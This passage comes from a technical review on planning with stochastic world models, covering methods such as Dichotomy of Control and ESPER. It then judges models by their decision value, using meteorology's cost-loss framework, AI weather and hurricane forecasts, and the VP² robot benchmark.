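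World action models, which output an action together with a video of its predicted result, allow the same kind of selection. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, drew 16 such pairs at each of 48 decisions and carried out every action in a simulator. Picking at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and picking the best action with hindsight succeeded 79.2% of the time. Picking by the scores they tested on the predictions recovered little of that difference. The test doesn't separate the effect of luck from other causes, but each action came with only one predicted future, so no score could average over the action's possible outcomes. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) ranks such pairs partly by how plausible the video is according to the model. This discourages choosing an action because its video shows a very unlikely success, but an action that succeeds half the time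 can still come with a plausible video of success.

### Separating choices from chance

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) states the principle these corrections share, which is to maximise over what the agent controls and take expectations over what it doesn't. In the paper's example, one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 and another always earns 10. Selecting the best trajectory favours the first action, even though its expected reward is only 1.

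A planner with a separate world model can follow the principle by fixing the actions, sampling the outcomes and averaging their costs, as CoLaP does. Villaflor and colleagues also train separate models for the agent's behaviour and for the world, each with its own discrete codes. Their planner tries every combination of codes and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. It did better than the joint models on simulated driving. Each code covers the whole planning horizon, so computation grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas a search tree with chance nodes grows exponentially. However, planning for the worst case makes the planner too cautious. Yang and colleagues also object that the codes can still contain information about chance.

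Paster and colleagues keep the sequence model but change what the user asks it for. Their method, ESPER, works in three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it if the cluster helps to predict how the environment responded.
2. A second network learns the average return in each cluster.
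3. The policy learns to act given this average instead of the return that each trajectory happened to earn.

In the example with expected rewards of 0 and 5, the clusters would correspond to the two actions, so asking for a reward of 5 would select the safe action. In tests where the best possible score was 1, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a version of 2048.

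Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, and that it blends two different behaviours if they have the same average return. Their method describes each trajectory by a latent variable z and requires that, given the history and the current action, z contain no information about the next reward or state. At decision time, it samples many values of z, estimates the expected return of each and acts on the one with the highest estimate. Picking the best is safe here because z can describe only the agent's behaviour.

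Two other changes to diffusion planners address different problems. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers the samples by an estimate of long-term advantage instead of the reward within a short horizon. The planner then accounts for later rewards, but a trajectory can still have a high advantage because of luck. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) merges many sampled plans into a tree to filter out unreliable ones. This guards against the model's faulty samples but not against chance in the world, and filtering out unusual samples may also remove a rare accident that could really happen.

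### Looking for hidden facts

An agent may be able to resolve uncertainty about a hidden fact by looking. *EpicWorldModel* addresses this case with a latent model that samples futures by flow matching. If a robot must find a fridge, some sampled futures after a right turn might show the fridge and others a bare wall.

Averaging the cost isn't enough to make the robot turn. As in the two-door task, the average squared distance to the goal penalises plans with varied outcomes, so it discourages looking into unknown parts of the room. *EpicWorldModel* therefore subtracts a bonus:

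score = average squared distance to the goal − β × variance of the samples,

where β sets how strongly the planner seeks uncertainty. The planner puts both terms on a common scale across the candidates before it combines them.

In a simulated kitchen, LeWorldModel's approach reached the goal in 45.0% of 60 episodes, or 58.3% with three times as many candidate plans. Sampling futures without the bonus raised success to 71.7%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80.0%. The bonus's effect depended on how much of the goal the robot could see at the start. When more than half of the goal was hidden, the bonus raised success from one episode in six to five in six. When the goal was fully visible, success fell from 21 of 22 episodes to 19. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because a robot that can already see the goal has no reason to explore. The deterministic model succeeded in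 only 10 of those 22 episodes, so sampling helped even when the goal wasn't hidden.

In a large maze, giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidates raised its success rate from 64.0% to 74.0%. The sampling model reached 76.5% without the bonus and 83.5% with it, so most of its lead over LeWorldModel with the extra candidates came from the bonus. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, neither more search nor sampling made much difference.

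The bonus could also lead the agent into danger, which these tasks could not reveal. Samples vary widely wherever outcomes differ, whether the agent is about to learn where the fridge is or whether the ice will hold, so a planner that seeks variance would be drawn towards thin ice. CoLaP's branching plans avoid this because an observation adds value to a plan only if it lets the agent choose a better next action. The bonus takes less compute and suits places where exploring can do no lasting harm.

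## Judging a model by the decisions it supports

A developer who replaces an averaging model with a sampler needs to know whether the agent now makes better decisions. Squared error can't answer this, because it is the quantity that the averaging model minimises. Suppose both models are perfect of their kind. If the real outcomes have variance σ², the conditional mean has an expected squared error of σ², and the average of M draws from the sampler has an error of

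σ²(1 + 1/M).

A single draw therefore has twice the error of the mean, and even the average of 50 draws has 2% more, so the sampler never has the lower error. It would fail a test on single draws and score about level with the old model on averages of many draws, although only the sampler can warn a planner about a collision. Alet and colleagues call blurring a common but "unphysical" way for weather models to lower their error.

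Meteorologists have a test that avoids this problem. They calculate how much money a forecast would save someone who has to act on it.

### The cost-loss model

Since the 1950s, meteorologists have described a forecast user by two numbers, the cost C of protecting against a storm and the loss L if the storm comes and the user is unprotected.

| | No storm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Don't protect | 0 | L |
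| Protect | C | C |

If the storm has probability p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the user should protect whenever p exceeds C/L.

Suppose a storm has a probability of 20% and would cause a loss of 100, so going unprotected costs 20 on average. A user who can buy protection for 10 should do so, and a user who would have to pay 30 should not. No yes-or-no forecast serves both of them. If the forecast is "no storm", the first user goes unprotected and loses 20 on average instead of paying 10. If it is "storm", the second user pays 30 for protection instead of losing 20 on average. A forecast of "20%" lets each of them choose correctly.

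An averaging model can also hide the risk of a storm. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a storm, and the wind will reach 30 m/s if it comes and 10 m/s if it doesn't. The mean is 14 m/s, so anyone who defines a storm as wind above 25 m/s will read the forecast as "no storm".

The car behind the cyclist faces the same kind of choice. The penalty is 5 for waiting and 100 for a collision, so the car should wait whenever the chance that the cyclist goes left exceeds 5%. The penalty for hitting the carrier bag is only 8, which raises the threshold to 5/8, or 62.5%, so a 50% chance of hitting it is acceptable. A planner therefore needs a model whose probability estimate falls on the correct side of the planner's threshold.

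Probabilistic scores such as CRPS don't reward averaging, but they measure the average benefit to all possible users, most of whom may not exist. The Brier score shows why. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Let α be a user's ratio C/L, and measure expenses in units of L. If the event occurs, users with α above p did not protect, and each wastes 1 − α compared with someone who knew the outcome. If it doesn't occur, users with α below p wasted α. Averaged over users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, the waste is

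(1 − p)²/2 if the event occurs, and p²/2 if it doesn't,

which is half the Brier score in both cases. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold that the variable could cross, such as every possible wind speed.

Price and colleagues point out that real cost-loss ratios for severe weather are typically small, around 0.01 to 0.2, so the Brier score gives much of its weight to ratios that few real users have. Suppose an accident has a probability of 1%. A model that assigns it zero probability has an average Brier score of 0.0100, and a correct model scores 0.0099. But if an agent can avoid a loss of 100 by paying 0.5, its average costs are 1 with the first model and 0.5 with the second. The correct model halves the agent's costs but improves the score by only 1%.

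### Relative economic value

To compare forecasts for one kind of user, meteorologists calculate the relative economic value:

value = (E_habit − E_forecast) / (E_habit − E_perfect).

Each E is the user's average expense. E_habit is the expense under the better of two fixed habits, always protecting or never protecting. E_forecast is the expense when the user follows the forecast, and E_perfect is the expense when the user knows the future perfectly. A value of 0 means the forecast is no better than the habit, and 1 means it is perfect.

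Suppose half of all days carry a 20% risk of a storm and the other half carry none, so storms occur on 10% of days. For the user with C = 10 and L = 100, always protecting and never protecting both cost 10 a day on average. Perfect knowledge would reduce this to 0.1 × 10 = 1. With the correct probabilities, the user protects on the risky half of days and pays 5 a day on average, so the forecast has a value of (10 − 5)/(10 − 1) = 0.56. The user with C = 30 never protects, with or without the forecast, so its value is 0. If the forecaster instead announced "storm" on every risky day and this second user protected each time, the average would rise to 15 a day and the value would be −0.71.

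The example also shows that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast valuable. A forecast of "10%" every day would match the frequency of storms exactly, but its value would be 0 for everyone.

### Turning a single forecast into an ensemble

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, used this measure to find out what a deterministic model gains when it is turned into an ensemble. They started with Aardvark Weather, which forecasts directly from satellite, ship, balloon and station measurements. Its encoder turns these measurements into a map of the current weather, and a second network, the processor, advances the map one day at a time.

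They added learned random noise to the encoder to represent gaps and errors in the measurements. In the processor they used dropout, which switches off a different random 5% of the network's units at every step. They then fine-tuned both networks with the fair CRPS. To make 49 forecasts, they drew the noise seven times and continued each draw with seven different series of dropout selections. The conversion took less than two days, using one multi-GPU machine at a time.

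Almeida and colleagues tested both versions on the weather of 2018. An event occurred when temperature, wind, pressure or a similar variable was in the highest or lowest tenth of values for its location. A user took protective action whenever at least a fraction C/L of the ensemble members predicted the event. The deterministic model could only give a probability of 0 or 1.

Ten days ahead, the deterministic forecast had a peak value of 0.07, and the ensemble's was 0.32. Averaging the ensemble reduced the root mean squared error by only 13.6% compared with the original model, so someone who saw only the errors could hardly tell how much more useful the forecasts had become.

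The ensemble also helped a wider range of users. One day ahead, the deterministic forecast had some value for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for those between 0.01 and 0.89. For users with very low ratios, protecting every day costs little compared with the loss they risk, so a forecast helps them only if it reliably identifies days when protection is unnecessary. A single forecast misses too many events to do this.

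Two to four days ahead, the ensemble's average temperature forecast at about 30 weather stations in the Pacific was up to 13% less accurate than the original model's, but its economic value was higher. For wind speed at stations worldwide, the error fell by 10 to 17%, but the gain in value was small after the first few days.

The ensemble received extra training that the original model did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using probabilities. The ensemble's CRPS was also 71% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble one day ahead, and 9 to 17% worse by day ten. Almeida and colleagues attribute part of this gap to Aardvark's coarse grid and limited set of measurements. They did not compare the economic value of the two ensembles.

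### Rare heat and cyclones

Price and colleagues calculated the value of GenCast's forecasts for much rarer events. For heat that occurs in a place about once in seven years, and a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, GenCast's one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was higher than the ensemble's by 11% at one day ahead, 38% at three days and 106% at five days. FGN later matched GenCast on extreme heat and outperformed it on extreme wind. It also did better on cyclone tracks for almost every ratio at which either model was useful, especially at low ratios and long lead times, which matter most for preparing.

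These values are not comparable with Almeida and colleagues' figures. Price and colleagues tried every possible probability threshold and kept the one that gave the highest value, which shows how valuable a forecast would be if someone first corrected its probabilities. Almeida and colleagues' users took the probabilities as they were. Most planners do the same, so this stricter method suits them better.

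Low ratios also require large ensembles. A user with a ratio of 0.01 should act once the probability reaches 1%, but the smallest nonzero probability that 50 members can give is 2%. An ensemble of 50 will usually miss an event with a probability of 0.5%, while one of 1,000 will almost always include it.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operational forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the center's *Forecast Verification Report* that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks beat every model that season except the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which was slightly more accurate 12 to 72 hours ahead. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, DeepMind's model equalled or slightly beat the official track forecast and was considerably better than the other individual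 models, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency.

In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models that its forecasters consult. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) reports that up to September 6 the model had a lower average track error than the official forecasts and all other publicly available guidance. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

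This record is impressive, but most of it concerns the average error of a single track. The 2025 comparison used the ensemble mean, which can lie between two groups of possible tracks, as the cyclist's mean position lies between the two sides. An accurate track also gives little information about damage. GraphCast predicted Hurricane Ian's position well but greatly underestimated its strength.

People who have to decide whether to evacuate need probabilities. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes increasing the number of scenarios per storm from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare but serious developments, such as Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening. The company uses these scenarios to map the probability of hurricane-force winds at each location. A hospital and a marina can use the same map, each applying its own cost-loss ratio to decide when to act.

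The cost-loss model doesn't account for losses from reversing a decision. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, warns that individual models can "wildly flip" between one forecast and the next. His forecasters decide which models to trust for each storm and blend them. Cangialosi and colleagues measure how much forecasts change from cycle to cycle as well as how accurate they are, because people can plan better around a stable forecast. Similarly, an agent that replans at every step may turn back halfway across the ice if its model's probabilities keep crossing its threshold.

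### Video scores and robot success

Robotics researchers can measure the value of a prediction directly by letting a robot act on it. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) introduces VP², a test of this kind with 310 simulated problems of 11 types, such as pushing a cube or opening a drawer. Only the video model changes between entries, while the training data, planner and cost function stay the same. The planner uses model predictive control, with ten predicted frames for each action sequence and an image as the goal.

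Tian, Finn and Wu first tested whether the usual video scores predict success. They trained FitVid and a variant of SVG, the latent-variable video models described earlier, with squared error as the reconstruction loss, then trained further versions with an added perceptual loss. This loss compares images by the features a trained network detects in them, and usually makes predictions look sharper. The table shows results for two of their tasks. Distances are Fréchet video distances, so lower is better.

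| Weight of perceptual loss | SVG variant, opening a slide: distance | Success | FitVid, pushing a block off a table: distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 58% | 20.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.9 | 10% | 9.8 | 75% |
| 10 | 22.6 | 10% | 7.3 | 83% |

In the block task, models that produced better videos also planned better. In the slide task, the model with the most realistic videos succeeded 10% of the time, while the version trained on squared error alone succeeded 58% of the time. Some models produced crisp videos of things that could not happen, such as the slide moving without the robot touching it. So sharper predictions are not enough to show that a replacement for a blurry model works.

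VP² also runs the same planner with the true simulator in place of a learned model. If the planner still fails, the problem is in the search or the cost function. On the easiest task, pushing a blue button, the planner did almost as well with the learned models as with the simulator, but on most other tasks it did much worse with them.

Later studies, such as Kim and colleagues' 2026 test of regret, also judge predictions by the actions they lead to. In such studies from the same year, Yuan and colleagues and Min and colleagues likewise found that scores of the predictions alone were a poor guide to good actions.

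A benchmark that uses the same planner for every model can still undervalue a model that samples several futures. In VP² the planner scores only one predicted video for each action sequence, so a model gains nothing from being able to produce several, and a lucky sample can make a bad plan look good. The scoring rule mattered greatly in Huang's robot test, where the same mixture model prevented nearly all collisions only when the planner scored the outcomes separately. A fair test therefore has to pair both the old and new models with both the old and new scoring rules.

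### A test protocol

The test needs tasks in which the same action can lead to different outcomes and the best action depends on how likely each outcome is. The thin-ice example, with its 20-step detour, would work if the colour of the ice indicated how likely it is to break.

| Chance that the ice breaks | Average steps if crossing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Cross |
| 10% | 14 | Cross |
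| 50% | 30 | Detour |

A planner that ignores the danger gets the last case wrong, and one that avoids all ice gets the first two wrong. Testing only at 50% would miss the second planner's errors. The developer can confirm that the fork is real by restarting the simulator from one saved state, repeating the same actions and checking that the outcomes differ.

The case with no risk is the control, where a sampler should do about as well as the deterministic model. If its advantage is as large on safe ice as on dangerous ice, the improvement comes from something else, such as a larger network or more training. In *EpicWorldModel*, for example, the sampler also beat the deterministic model when the robot could see the whole goal.

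Both systems should get the same computing time. In VP², predicting ten frames for 200 action sequences took 220 seconds with a diffusion model, 5.6 seconds with the full FitVid and 0.29 seconds with its smallest version. In the time the diffusion model needs for 200 candidates, the smallest FitVid could evaluate about 150,000. The deterministic planner should be allowed to use the time it saves for a longer search, as in the CoLaP study, or for a larger model. If the robot has to react within a fixed time, that limit should apply to both systems.

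The developer next checks the predicted probabilities of the events that matter, such as falls and collisions. They group recorded situations by predicted probability and compare the prediction for each group with how often the event occurred. This takes many recordings, because for an event predicted at 5%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 50 cases and 1 point with 400. The planner also has to draw enough samples. With eight, the smallest estimate above zero is 12.5%, which is too coarse to show whether the cyclist's chance of going left is above or below the car's 5% threshold.

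Weather researchers use an easier, more general check of calibration, which ranks the real outcome among the ensemble members. With nine members there are ten possible ranks, and each should occur 10% of the time. If the outcome too often falls below or above all the members, the ensemble is usually overconfident. But an ensemble can pass this test on average and still leave out a rare accident.

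The system with the higher success rate is better, unless some failures are much worse than others. In that case, the developer should compare average cost instead, or at least count accidents separately from late arrivals. With 50 episodes per system and success rates near 80%, the difference between two systems has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck. With 400 episodes, the standard error is 2.8 points. Giving both systems the same starting states and the same hidden facts, such as which door is locked, usually reduces the standard error further.

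A planner that uses the true simulator shows how much improvement was possible, just as a perfect forecast does in calculations of economic value. On the locked-door task, for example, branching plans improved CoLaP's result by 12 percentage points. With the true simulator and true times, the improvement was 28 points, so CoLaP achieved 43% of what was possible.
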